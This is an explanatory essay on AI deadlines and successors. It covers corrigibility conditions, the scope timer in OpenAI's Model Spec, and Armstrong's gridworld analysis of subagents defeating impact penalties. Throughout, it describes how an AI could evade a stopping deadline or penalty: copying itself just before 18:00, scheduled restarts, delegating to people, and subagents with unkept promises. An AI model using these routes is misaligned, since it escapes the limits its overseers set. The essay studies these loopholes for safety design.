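# What Counts as an AI Creating a Successor When Its Time Horizon Is Limited

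## The rule that successors share their creator's deadline

An AI agent is a system that acts on its own over time to pursue a goal someone has set for it, for example by sending messages, buying things or running programs. One way to control an agent is for its operator to set a deadline, after which it must stop until a person authorises it again. The deadline is easy to enforce for a single program on a single computer, because the operator can switch the program off.

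A deadline is harder to enforce once the AI can make or start other things that act. An AI that has to stop on Friday could start a second AI on Thursday and give it no stopping time. The obvious fix is to require that any *successor*, meaning anything the AI creates to carry on its work, stop no later than the AI itself. This rule clearly covers a copy of the AI, but it is less clear whether it covers a timed script, an employee with instructions or a cash prize. Unless the rule settles such cases, an AI can follow its wording and still have its work continue past the deadline.

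### The museum example

Suppose a museum authorises an AI to promote an exhibition until 18:00 on Friday. The exhibition opens on Monday. The AI has an advertising budget, an email account and access to the museum's computers, and it can write to the staff. Before Friday evening it could do any of these things:

| What the AI does by Friday 18:00 | What goes on over the weekend |
|---|---|
| Starts a copy of itself | The copy plans, writes to newspapers and changes its plans when they fail |
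| Schedules a daily advertising script | The script buys the same advertisement every morning |
| Trains a small model to answer visitors | The model replies to whoever writes in |
| Asks an employee to keep phoning schools | The employee decides whom to call and what to tell them |
| Founds a promotion company | The company's staff look for publicity and may hire others |
| Posts a prize for whoever brings the most visitors | Strangers compete to bring people in |
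| Puts up printed posters | The posters hang there and people read them |

Unlike the script, the posters don't pursue a goal, even though they may well bring in more visitors on Monday and so have an effect after the deadline. If rain tears one down, nothing in the arrangement replaces it, and if the museum moves the opening to Tuesday, the posters still show Monday. A rule against lasting effects of this kind would forbid nearly all the work the museum wanted, since the exhibition is promoted by Friday so that people will come on Monday.

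### Two kinds of limit

People use "limited time horizon" for two different limits. A *stopping deadline* D is the time after which the AI must take no action. A *planning horizon* H is the latest time whose events count toward the AI's goals, so any two courses of events that are identical up to H get the same score, however much they differ afterwards.

If the museum's AI must stop at 18:00 on Friday but is scored by the number of visitors on Monday, it can't act over the weekend, but what happens then still affects its score. Anything that keeps working to attract visitors for Monday raises that score, so the AI has a reason to set such a thing up. The deadline is part of that reason, because without it the AI could write to the schools itself on Saturday.

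If the AI is instead scored only by the tickets it sells up to Friday 18:00, it has no reason to arrange anything for the weekend, but it may still leave something running. On Wednesday it starts the advertising script, because advertisements sell tickets on Thursday and Friday. Writing an end date into the script would take a minute, which the AI could use to answer one more enquiry and perhaps sell one more ticket. The money the script spends on Saturday doesn't affect its score, so the AI answers the enquiry. It leaves an open-ended process running out of indifference, without any aim of acting past Friday.

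"Deadline" on its own will mean the stopping deadline. An AI with an early deadline and a long planning horizon has a motive to look for ways around the deadline. An AI with a short planning horizon lacks that motive, but it also has no reason to clean up after itself. Setting both limits to Friday therefore removes the motive without giving the AI a reason to clean up. An AI with a short planning horizon also won't necessarily build helpers that share it. If a helper with long-term ambitions for the museum sells more tickets by Friday than one without them, the AI has a reason to build the ambitious one.

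### The inheritance rule and its three questions

Write D(x) for the deadline of a thing x, and let c be the creator, the AI that is under a deadline and makes, starts or arranges something else. The *inheritance rule* is then:

if x is a successor of c, then D(x) ≤ D(c).

In the museum, no successor may have a deadline later than Friday 18:00. A successor with no end date has an infinite D, so it breaks the rule from the moment it starts, even if it crashes on Friday afternoon.

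The rule also applies to chains of successors. If c creates x and x creates z, then D(z) ≤ D(x) ≤ D(c), so nothing in the chain outlasts the original AI. But this holds only if every link counts as a successor. Suppose the AI asks an employee to keep the promotion going, and on Saturday the employee starts a new AI to help with the calls. If the employee counts as a successor, the Friday deadline applies to the new AI. Otherwise, the new AI may run for a year.

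All the difficulty sits in the word "successor", so it helps to take the rule apart. On the ordinary reading, x breaks the rule when three things are true together:

- x is an agent, and so more than an object or a lasting effect;
- c created x;
- x runs past D(c).

Because a breach requires all three conditions, an AI with a motive to act past Friday can avoid one by making any of them false. It can make the helper so simple that nobody would call it an agent, for instance by leaving a script instead of a copy. It can get somebody else to do the creating, for instance by writing the employee a guide to starting the copy. Or it can ensure that nothing runs continuously past the deadline, for instance by having the copy stop at 18:00 and the computer's scheduler start a new one from the same files on Saturday morning. Earlier attempts to penalise an AI for large effects on the world had a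 similar problem, since the AI could get something else to cause them.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

A similar, older requirement comes from work on shutdown buttons. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Even shutdown, the crudest such intervention, is hard to secure, because an AI with almost any goal achieves more by staying on. A capable agent might disable the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build new agents that have no button.

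Their model has three steps. The agent acts, it observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and it acts once more. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation (call it N) and another that rewards shutting down (call it S), and they want to combine the two into a single function U. Soares and colleagues set five conditions on U:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
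2. It gives no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It gives no incentive to bring the pressing about.
4. It gives an incentive to build sub-agents or successor agents "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands".
5. In all other respects the agent maximises N.

The list has lasted. Nayebi (2026) still restates the five conditions as the definition of corrigibility.

The fourth condition is the inheritance rule with a button in place of a date, and it was the one that their main candidate for U failed outright. That candidate, *utility indifference*, pays the agent compensation when the programmers press the button. For a first action a, the compensation is

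f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent gets N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does. In the pressed case the two S terms cancel in expectation, so both cases are worth E[N | not pressed; a], and the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

The same cancellation removes any reason to build obedient machinery. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software to control heavy machines on a building site. Suppose software that ignores the button gives N = 100 and S = −1000, while software that obeys it takes slightly more work and gives N = 99 and S = 0. For the disobedient software the compensation is 100 − (−1000) = 1100, so even after a press the agent expects −1000 + 1100 = 100. For the obedient software it expects 99. It therefore picks the disobedient software, and they prove it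 would do so however little work this saves and however much harm it does. They note that a different version of the technique, by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs.

The machinery case also matters for the meaning of "successor". The fourth condition is about agents, but the paper doesn't define "sub-agent" or "successor agent". Yet in the example, control software breaks the condition, and that software might be no more of an agent than the museum's advertising script.

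An alternative is to list the forbidden creations and attach a penalty to each. Soares and colleagues considered this approach, including a penalty for building new agents without shutdown buttons, and thought it generally unsatisfactory. They argue that an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for a way to do so that falls outside the penalty's definition of deception, and that a system running such a search is dangerous even if the search fails. The same argument seems to apply to a penalty on successors, since the agent would look for something that does a successor's work but falls outside the definition. If so, no definition is safe with an AI that badly wants to get past its deadline, though a definition could still be useful with an AI that is merely careless or is trying to comply.

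They also left open two questions that come up again when an agent has a deadline. The first is how much of its resources an agent should use to keep its creations obedient. There has to be a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The second is how an agent should shut down when its work is unfinished. An agent halfway through constructing a building could drop the controls of its machines at once, which may endanger people nearby, or it could take the building down first, which would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. The museum's AI has a milder version of this problem if it has promised to call forty schools back by Saturday.

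A deadline differs from a button in two ways. First, a deadline is easier to pass on. A creator can write the date into a successor at the start, much as an access permission can carry an expiry time, whereas a sub-agent has to keep checking for a button press because nobody knows beforehand when it will come. Second, the creator knows the deadline from the beginning, so it has all the time until then to prepare.

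### The timer in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, applies something close to the inheritance rule to commercial products. For a task with many steps, the user and the assistant must share a "scope of autonomy", which fixes the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or using data) and the points at which it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as `allowed_tools`, `max_cost` and `latest_time`. These provisions have "root" authority, so neither developers nor users can override them.

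Each scope needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out the assistant "ceases actions until a new scope is confirmed". A person can renew this deadline. The assistant needs explicit authorisation for high-risk activities, which include spawning sub-agents, hacking, deception, resource acquisition and self-modification. If it delegates work, it must hold every sub-agent and third party, "and their sub-agents in turn", to the same scope and to any later change in it, including a request to stop work. Since the timer is part of the scope, sub-agents at every level have the same timer.

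This clause covers delegating work, whereas the 2015 condition covers constructing, so the clause is much wider. The AI did not create the museum employee, who existed long before it did, but she could easily be a third party to whom it delegated work. However, "delegated" is vague. In an example from the same pages, the assistant offers to book a business trip to London, with all reservations complete within 24 hours. The driver who meets the traveller at the airport will probably be working long after those 24 hours are up. If the assistant delegated work to the driver, an ordinary taxi booking breaks the clause. If it did not, someone has to explain how the employee who phones schools on Saturday is different. Presumably the difference is between a finished purchase and a continuing assignment, but OpenAI does not make that distinction.

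The assistant must ensure that its delegates respect stop-work requests, but it may not act once its own timer has run out. It therefore cannot pass on a request that arrives on Saturday, and the delegates would have to take such requests directly from a person. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

OpenAI has since revised the text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes of 18 August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of the model's abilities, and do not mention scope or delegation. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 regrouped the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the revised text keeps the London booking, with a budget and a 24-hour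 limit that the model must not exceed even where the user would benefit. Clubic reports no change to the sentences on the shutdown timer and sub-agents, but their wording may still have changed.

One change may loosen the treatment of delegation. In 2025 OpenAI listed delegating to a sub-agent, under a root-level heading, among the side effects the assistant should minimise. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Another change tightens the treatment. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points to a new note that the model should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action. "Indirect action" could include a script or a prize that is not a sub-agent. Whether it covers a particular script or prize would depend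 on whether the AI was circumventing its deadline, and judging that requires knowing what the script or prize was for.

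## How delegation got around impact measures

An *impact measure* is a penalty that designers put into an AI's objective to discourage large effects on the world, in the hope that an AI with a badly chosen goal will do less damage. Researchers proposed several such penalties between 2017 and 2020. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, then showed in detail how an AI could get around some of them by building a second agent. An AI uses a *delegation loophole* like this when it satisfies a rule about its own actions by having something else act instead. An AI that starts a copy of itself just before its deadline uses the same loophole.

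### Attainable utility preservation

The penalty he examined most closely is *attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019). It is based on the observation that an action with a large effect usually changes how well the agent could pursue many unrelated goals. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes less able to achieve every goal that needs the machine, while one that gets the keys to the whole factory becomes more able to achieve most goals. So the designer picks some auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent is not supposed to pursue, and penalizes the agent for any change in its ability to earn them.

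Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward of type Rᵢ that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and from then on does whatever is best for Rᵢ. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Here R is the reward for the actual task, λ sets how cautious the agent is, and SCALE(s), the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The museum's AI would become worse at anything that takes money if it spent its whole budget on one advertisement, and better at nearly everything if it obtained the director's password. The formula penalizes both changes because it uses the absolute difference.

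The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids shutdown loses no abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not stop it. Turner and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld with an off-switch, and the agent with the losses-only penalty disabled the switch while the agent with the full penalty left it alone. The full penalty was also the only version to get the best result in all five of their test worlds, where the possible side effects included wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person. They drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five could be enough. None of the five worlds contained anything the agent could use to build another agent.

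### The two baselines

Any such penalty compares the present state with some other state, called the *baseline*. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which the formula above uses, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its latest turn only.

Turner and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline because the inaction baseline can produce strange behaviour. They rewarded a robot for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. Under the inaction baseline, the robot rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase was a lasting difference from the world without the robot. Under the stepwise baseline, the rescue counts as an impact only once, so the robot has no reason to undo it.

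The stepwise baseline handles delayed effects poorly. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every turn the agent stays on, γ = 0.996, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two turns. If it disables the switch now, its expected reward is 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch next turn, so its expected reward is 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than being shut down. The designer can correct this with *rollouts*, in which the agent imagines doing nothing for several turns after each option and compares the results at the end. In this example, the agent would still be on if it had disabled the switch and off if it had not, so the penalty is large.

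### Armstrong's gridworld

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) sets the problem in a grid. A robot moves one square per turn, horizontally or vertically, and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. It can assemble three parts to its west into a second robot, the subagent. A blue button is in the east. The first time any robot steps on the button, the first robot gets a reward of 1, discounted by γ for every turn taken. The first robot gains just as much if the subagent steps on the button.

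The world also has a red button. The only auxiliary reward is 1, given the first time any robot steps on this button. Pressing it isn't part of the task. The reward is there to measure the robot's power, which here means how soon it could get the red button pressed. V stands for that ability. A robot d squares away with no helper has V = γ^d. The robot starts 8 squares away, so with γ = 0.9 (chosen here for easy arithmetic), V = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

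A short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and stays at least eight squares from the red one. A door just west of the blue button lets robots through only eastwards. A robot that has gone through can't return to the red button, so it has no power over that button even when it is close.

### Why building the subagent costs nothing

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty each turn for the difference between acting and doing nothing. It stays in place while it assembles the subagent, and its quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there. V is therefore 0.43 whether it fits the next part or stands idle, so the penalty is zero on every turn of the assembly.

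Switching on the subagent could change V, which measures what the robot could achieve by heading for the red button, because a second robot might reach the button sooner or block the way. So the robot programs the subagent beforehand to do nothing for its first two turns and then act freely. If two turns are too few, the robot can program the subagent to help or hinder it just enough to keep V the same if the robot heads for the red button, and to act freely otherwise. V stays the same because it doesn't depend on what the subagent does when the robot isn't heading for the button.

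From then on the robot stands still for ever. Its action each turn is ∅, the same as the baseline action, so the two resulting states are identical and the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. An earlier post in Armstrong's series, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, concludes that under this baseline a subagent undermines every impact measure, including those that don't refer to the agent's abilities.

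Rollouts help only partly. If the imagined future has the robot following some policy other than doing nothing, the subagent can behave well while the robot follows that policy and do as it likes once the robot departs from it, which the robot does immediately by standing still. If the imagined policy is to do nothing, this trick fails because the subagent can't tell the imagined case from the real one. The stepwise baseline then becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is built.

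### The route closed to the first robot

Under the inaction baseline, standing still doesn't cancel the penalty. Nothing moves in this world unless a robot moves it, so the baseline state is always the starting state and the baseline value is always 0.43. Armstrong first considers a penalty on gains only:

penalty = max(0, V − 0.43).

If the robot takes the short corridor, it reaches the square just above the red button. There it is one step from the button, so V = 0.9 and the penalty is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47, multiplied by the designer's chosen weight. If the weight is large, the robot takes the winding corridor instead and earns 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05.

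Now suppose the first robot builds the subagent and sends it down the short corridor, which takes 9 turns. When the subagent stands on that same square above the red button, the first robot is still at its starting point, eight squares away. V is defined by what the first robot could do, so V = 0.43 and the penalty is zero. If V were defined by what the subagent could do, the penalty would be 0.47. If the assembly takes four turns, the blue button is worth 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25, about five times what the robot could earn by going itself. Delegating earns more as long as the assembly takes fewer than 19 turns.

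Without the one-way door, the last squares of the winding corridor are close enough to the red button that the first robot would incur a penalty there. Sending a subagent therefore has a lower penalty than any other way to get the blue button pressed, so the penalty meant to limit the robot's impact gives it an even stronger reason to build a second robot.

### Which restrictions survive

The subagent is still partly constrained under the inaction baseline. If the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, where nobody can pass without stepping on it, the subagent has to go the long way round. If it headed straight for the button, the first robot could get the button pressed just by waiting, and V would climb towards 1. The rule that was supposed to prevent the ability to press the button now prevents only the pressing.

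This second rule is much weaker, as Armstrong shows by changing the auxiliary reward so that a robot receives it only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can walk onto the button, wait one extra turn and move on without affecting the reward. The first robot can't do that without a penalty, because V is calculated as if it would use its position to collect the reward.

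Penalties on *lost* ability are harder to get around. In another version of the world, the subagent has no legs, so the robot must hand over its own. The red button is 15 turns away, so giving up its legs reduces the robot's V from 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 to zero, and the robot is penalized for the loss. If the subagent obeys orders, the robot can avoid this loss because it could send the subagent to the red button. The penalty still achieves its purpose in that case, since the robot and subagent together keep the ability that the designer wanted to preserve.

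Armstrong applied these results to attainable utility, *relative reachability* and "twenty billion questions". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) introduced relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It penalizes the agent when it can no longer reach states that it could have reached in the baseline. Twenty billion questions penalizes changes in a huge list of facts about the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples.

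| Measure | Can the agent build the subagent? | Does this neutralise the penalty under the stepwise baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Under the inaction baseline, the first two measures still work when the agent builds a subagent, but for different reasons. Twenty billion questions doesn't mention any agent, so a change in the air pressure in Dhaka counts the same whichever robot causes it. Relative reachability refers to one agent's abilities, but it penalizes only losses. The subagent gets around attainable utility preservation because that measure refers to one agent and was also meant to limit how powerful that agent becomes.

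The "probably" and "mostly" are justified because Armstrong's proof shows only that suitable subagents exist, and his examples show only that a person can design one when there is a single auxiliary reward. With hundreds of rewards, the subagent has to balance many abilities. Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage this, partly because the penalty doesn't have to be zero, only smaller than the penalty for the other useful things the agent could do.

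Armstrong's *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful gives another example. A long corridor has glowing squares in alcoves along one side, and a robot that touches one can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button is reachable only by teleporting, so the penalty keeps the robot from getting any closer to a glowing square, and it zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves away. Then it builds a subagent, which walks straight to the nearest glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The subagent has gained the power the designer wanted to prevent, although the first robot is no more powerful than before.

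### The boulder

The obvious fix is to add the subagent's ability to the penalty, but Armstrong objects that the designer would have to specify in advance what a subagent is and what it could do. The robot could send something that makes no choices, such as a boulder rolling down the corridor towards the blue button. As the boulder passes the red button, the extended penalty depends on how soon the boulder could reach that button if it wanted to, which has no sensible answer. The same problem arises for a subagent with a fixed program, because its code prevents it from turning south just as momentum prevents the boulder.

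Armstrong later called identifying subagents in general an unsolved problem, and said he felt it was unsolvable. He was replying to a reader who thought the designer could avoid defining a subagent by using an auxiliary reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent exists. In a rollout where the robot does nothing, the world stays in that starting state if there is no subagent and soon leaves it if there is one, so the designer needs to recognise only the starting state.

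The reader seems to be right about a world where only the AI changes anything. It's harder to see how the proposal would work in a museum, where the world leaves its starting state every second even if the AI does nothing. The designer would have to choose which changes matter, and penalizing those changes would be less like penalizing the agent's power and more like the twenty billion questions. Armstrong's second answer was that penalizing the subagent isn't enough by itself, because creating one might still be the agent's lowest-penalty way to complete its task.

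Later formal work has tended to take the missing definition as given. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which modifies an AI's goal so that the AI accepts updates to it, uses the term *secondary agents* for all agents that descend from a given one, however many generations later. The term doesn't specify what counts as creating an agent. For its result on secondary agents, the paper assumes a known set of actions that create agents without the desired property. Armstrong's example makes it unclear whether setting a boulder rolling belongs in that set. Formal tests of agency might settle some such cases.

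### Giving up control

The subagent escapes the penalty only if its maker can't command it, because the penalty counts what an obedient subagent can do as its maker's own ability. Suppose the subagent stands just above the red button and would obey the order "go south". Its maker can then get the button pressed in one turn by shouting, so V = 0.9 and the penalty is 0.47 again, the same as if the maker had walked there itself.

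To evade the penalty, the robot has to give up some control over the subagent. It fixes the subagent's program as early as it can, because being able to reprogram a half-finished subagent to press the red button would also raise V. A penalty on lost ability gives the robot a reason to keep control instead. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) expects that an agent that must keep its options open in an uncertain world with limited resources will build only sub-agents it can easily stop or redirect. Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses in ability, so the best subagent for getting around it would obey the robot just enough to keep the robot's ability unchanged.

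This seemingly narrow target is easier to hit if the subagent makes promises it will never have to keep. In the teleporter world, the subagent can commit itself to carrying the first robot to the red button in two turns if the robot ever asks. The promise keeps V at its old value, and the robot never asks. In Armstrong's extreme example, a robot is shut in a box inside its own subagent, which has promised to obey the robot in circumstances that will never arise. Together, the two are equivalent to the original robot with fewer restrictions.

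### The same result without a subagent

Armstrong thinks subagents are only the clearest case of a more general fault. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions". Suppose the penalty has deterred the robot from taking the short corridor, which runs past the red button, but the robot can alter itself so that it can't turn while walking. It could then go down the corridor on its own without any penalty, because its measured power stays low when it can't step aside to press the button.

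Naiff and Goel point out that the agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of building a subagent. A definition of "subagent" that covered every machine the robot might build would still leave out the museum employee.

### Turner's reply

Turner answered by changing what the penalty measures. He argued that the loophole exists because the auxiliary rewards only stand in for power. An agent can hold its ability to earn the stand-in rewards constant while its ability to reach its real goal grows enormously. He therefore dropped the auxiliary rewards and put the agent's own reward R in their place. After some further changes, the penalty for an action a in state s is

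λ · max(0, E[V_R after a] − E[V_R after ∅]) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)).

V_R is the most R the agent could expect to earn from a state onwards, and E is the expected value. The numerator is how much more R the agent could expect to earn in future than if it had done nothing this turn. The denominator is how much R it would expect to lose by doing nothing for one turn, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from becoming negligible once the agent is already powerful.

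Turner's measure deals with the subagent in the short corridor, which the first robot built to get more R, because it counts a robot that is about to get more R as having gained power. To keep the penalty at zero permanently, a subagent would have to hold down the robot's ability to earn R, which would leave little reason to build it. In a test with an off-switch, the agent resisted correction only when λ was 0.125 or less. Under the simplest version of the old penalty, it resisted for any λ up to 1.

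It doesn't deal with the comparison to ∅. Once a subagent is running, the first robot can stand still and incur no penalty, as before. The robot can also build the subagent without a penalty. Armstrong imagines that the assembly takes N turns and that the robot programs the subagent to act according to when it is finished. If finished on turn N, the subagent holds the robot back for one turn and then pursues R. If finished on turn N + 1, it pursues R immediately. Whether the robot continues or pauses on a given turn of the assembly, the pursuit of R begins at the same time and the expected R is the same, so the penalty is zero. Turner largely accepted this diagnosis and counted the incentive to commit to permanent inaction among the main remaining problems. He doubted that it was fatal, since earlier objections had turned out to come from faulty design choices that he could fix.

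The new version also loses part of the old one's appeal. Krakovna objected that an agent's reward is usually not a good approximation of what people want, and that if it were, nobody would need an impact measure. An AI rewarded for selling museum tickets would receive no penalty for breaking a vase that has no bearing on ticket sales, though the old version, with its random auxiliary rewards, might have penalized it.

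*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the original penalty, adjusting λ from experience to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen level. Adjusting λ makes no difference for Armstrong's subagent, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends a safety guarantee to agents that spawn other agents, but a version of the penalty is only one of its five ranked objectives, which include separate ones for deferring to people and keeping the off-switch within their reach.

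### From power to deadlines

"This agent does nothing after Friday" refers to one agent, as V did, so it stays true of the museum's AI no matter what its copy does on Saturday. The resemblance to the stepwise baseline is especially close because both cases involve standing still. The robot avoided all further penalties by doing so once the subagent was running, and an agent with a deadline has to do so once the deadline passes.

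In most other respects a deadline is easier to get around. The penalty depended on what the robot could have done, so the subagent had to idle for two turns or make promises about events that would never happen. A deadline involves no such comparison, so the museum's AI can comply by starting a copy with no special programming at 17:59 and stopping at 18:00. A deadline for the AI alone also puts no limit on what the copy does, whereas Armstrong's subagent still had to keep off the red button under the inaction baseline. But an AI can't get around a deadline by restricting its own future options, because it still has to stop on Friday.

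The trade-off between control and evasion mostly disappears too. Armstrong's robot had to give up control of its subagent to escape the penalty. The museum's AI can direct its copy in full detail until 18:00 and can't direct anything after that, so it gives up only control that the deadline would have ended anyway. This counts against defining a successor as whatever the AI still controls. That definition would cover nothing after the deadline, and before the deadline an AI could avoid it by giving up control early, as the robot did.

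The inheritance rule is the counterpart of adding the subagent's ability to the penalty, so it must also specify which things count. But applying it requires less information about them. To work out a boulder's power, the designer has to imagine the boulder choosing another direction. To give it a deadline, the designer only has to know when it will stop rolling and whether somebody can stop it sooner. Like the boulder, the museum's advertising script never chooses anything, but an end date still makes sense for it. The problem is that an end date also makes sense for the posters, because somebody could take them down at 18:00 on Friday.

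## When is the thing that was made an agent?

On its ordinary reading the inheritance rule covers only agents, so somebody has to decide which of the things the museum's AI leaves behind are agents. Four of them form a useful series, because each does a little more than the one before:

- a *poster*, which hangs on a wall;
- a *fixed script*, which buys the same advertisement every morning;
- a *budget script*, which does the same but spends more whenever visits to the ticket page have fallen;
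- a *language-model script*, which sends the latest figures to a language model every morning and does what the model suggests.

All four may bring in visitors on Monday, so their effects don't distinguish them. People usually mean to distinguish a lasting effect from the continued pursuit of a goal. A lasting effect persists until it wears off, while something that pursues a goal changes its behaviour when that behaviour stops serving the goal. By this standard the poster clearly isn't an agent and the language-model script probably is, but the two scripts in the middle are hard to place. Researchers have proposed three formal tests of agency, which give different results for these two scripts.

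### The causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would switch to another policy when what it does began to have different consequences. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. They contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Armstrong's boulder also fails the test, since it would keep rolling no matter what lay at the end of the corridor.

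The test is an experiment. In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, which swaps the two numbers. If the mouse starts going left, its policy has responded to a change in what its actions lead to.

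The mouse must be able to find out about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new arrangement for many trials and looks at what the mouse does once it has had time to learn. Moving the cheese in a single trial would prove nothing, because a mouse that hadn't noticed would still go right.

The experimenter also has to rule out systems that respond for reasons other than the consequences of their choices. To do so, she stops the mouse's choice from having its usual effects, for example by making its position independent of which way it turns. A mouse that turned left to get the cheese now has no reason to adapt to where the cheese is. If its policy still changes whenever the cheese moves, it is responding to something other than the consequences. A similar test distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the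 cheese, then its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify the decisions and goals in a system, under assumptions that include agents always choosing their best response.

Suppose on Saturday the newspaper starts printing the wrong opening date in the museum's advertisement, so every copy now loses visitors. The poster and the fixed script carry on as before. The budget script always responds to visits in the same way, even though responding at all makes it look adaptive. When visits fall, it spends more, which loses more visitors, so it spends more again. A thermostat would fail for the same reason if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, because it would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold.

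Only the language-model script might pass. If the model reads that visits have dropped each time spending rose, it may well suggest stopping. Its weights are fixed, like the thermostat's wiring, but it can respond to new information in its input, much as a person can. The script would still fail if it sent the model too little information to notice the problem.

### Counting the maker

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but it is one when considered together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, the same way. The finished policy usually isn't an agent by itself, because it no longer adapts, but the training process is. They think this matters because simple agents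 get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A test for agency that counts the maker's choices is too broad to use for a deadline. It would make the fixed script an agent, since the AI would have chosen another advertisement had it expected people to react differently. But the AI would also have worded the poster differently, so everything it makes for a purpose would pass the test.

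An experimenter can mistake the maker's decisions for those of the thing it made, because the result depends on which variables she includes. If she leaves a decision out of her model, the procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. Suppose she leaves out the museum's AI and varies the public's taste during the week. The wording of the posters will change in response, and she will conclude that the posters are deciding something. One remedy is to change the world only after the deadline of 18:00 on Friday, when the AI can no longer respond, and see what still adapts.

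The procedure also merges agents that share a goal into a single agent, a fault that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct. It might therefore treat a copy with the same goal as the museum's AI as the AI itself, still making decisions on Saturday. This mistake would help someone enforcing a deadline, because the copy's decisions would count as the AI's own.

### The predictive test

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat something as having goals when doing so helps them predict it. They compare describing a system as a *device*, by listing what it does in each situation, with describing it as an *agent*, by naming a goal and predicting that the system will mostly do what best achieves that goal.

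Let M_d be the average probability that the device descriptions gave to the behaviour the observer saw, and M_g the same for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, −ln M_g was 11.31 and −ln M_d was 18.16. With a difference of 6.85, the path was about 940 times as probable under the goals as under the devices, so P(agent) ≈ 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one.

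Their formulas also work for the museum. Suppose an observer watches the budget script for ten mornings, five of them after a fall in visits. Each morning the script can raise its spending or leave it alone. A device description has to learn separately what the script does after a fall and what it does otherwise. Each run of five identical responses gets a probability of 1/6, so M_d = 1/36. Now take a single goal, keeping visits up without wasting money, and suppose that raising spending after a fall is always best for it. The goal already gives the right response in both situations, so the observer has to learn only how reliably the script makes it. That gives M_g = 1/11, and

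P(agent) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47 ≈ 0.77.

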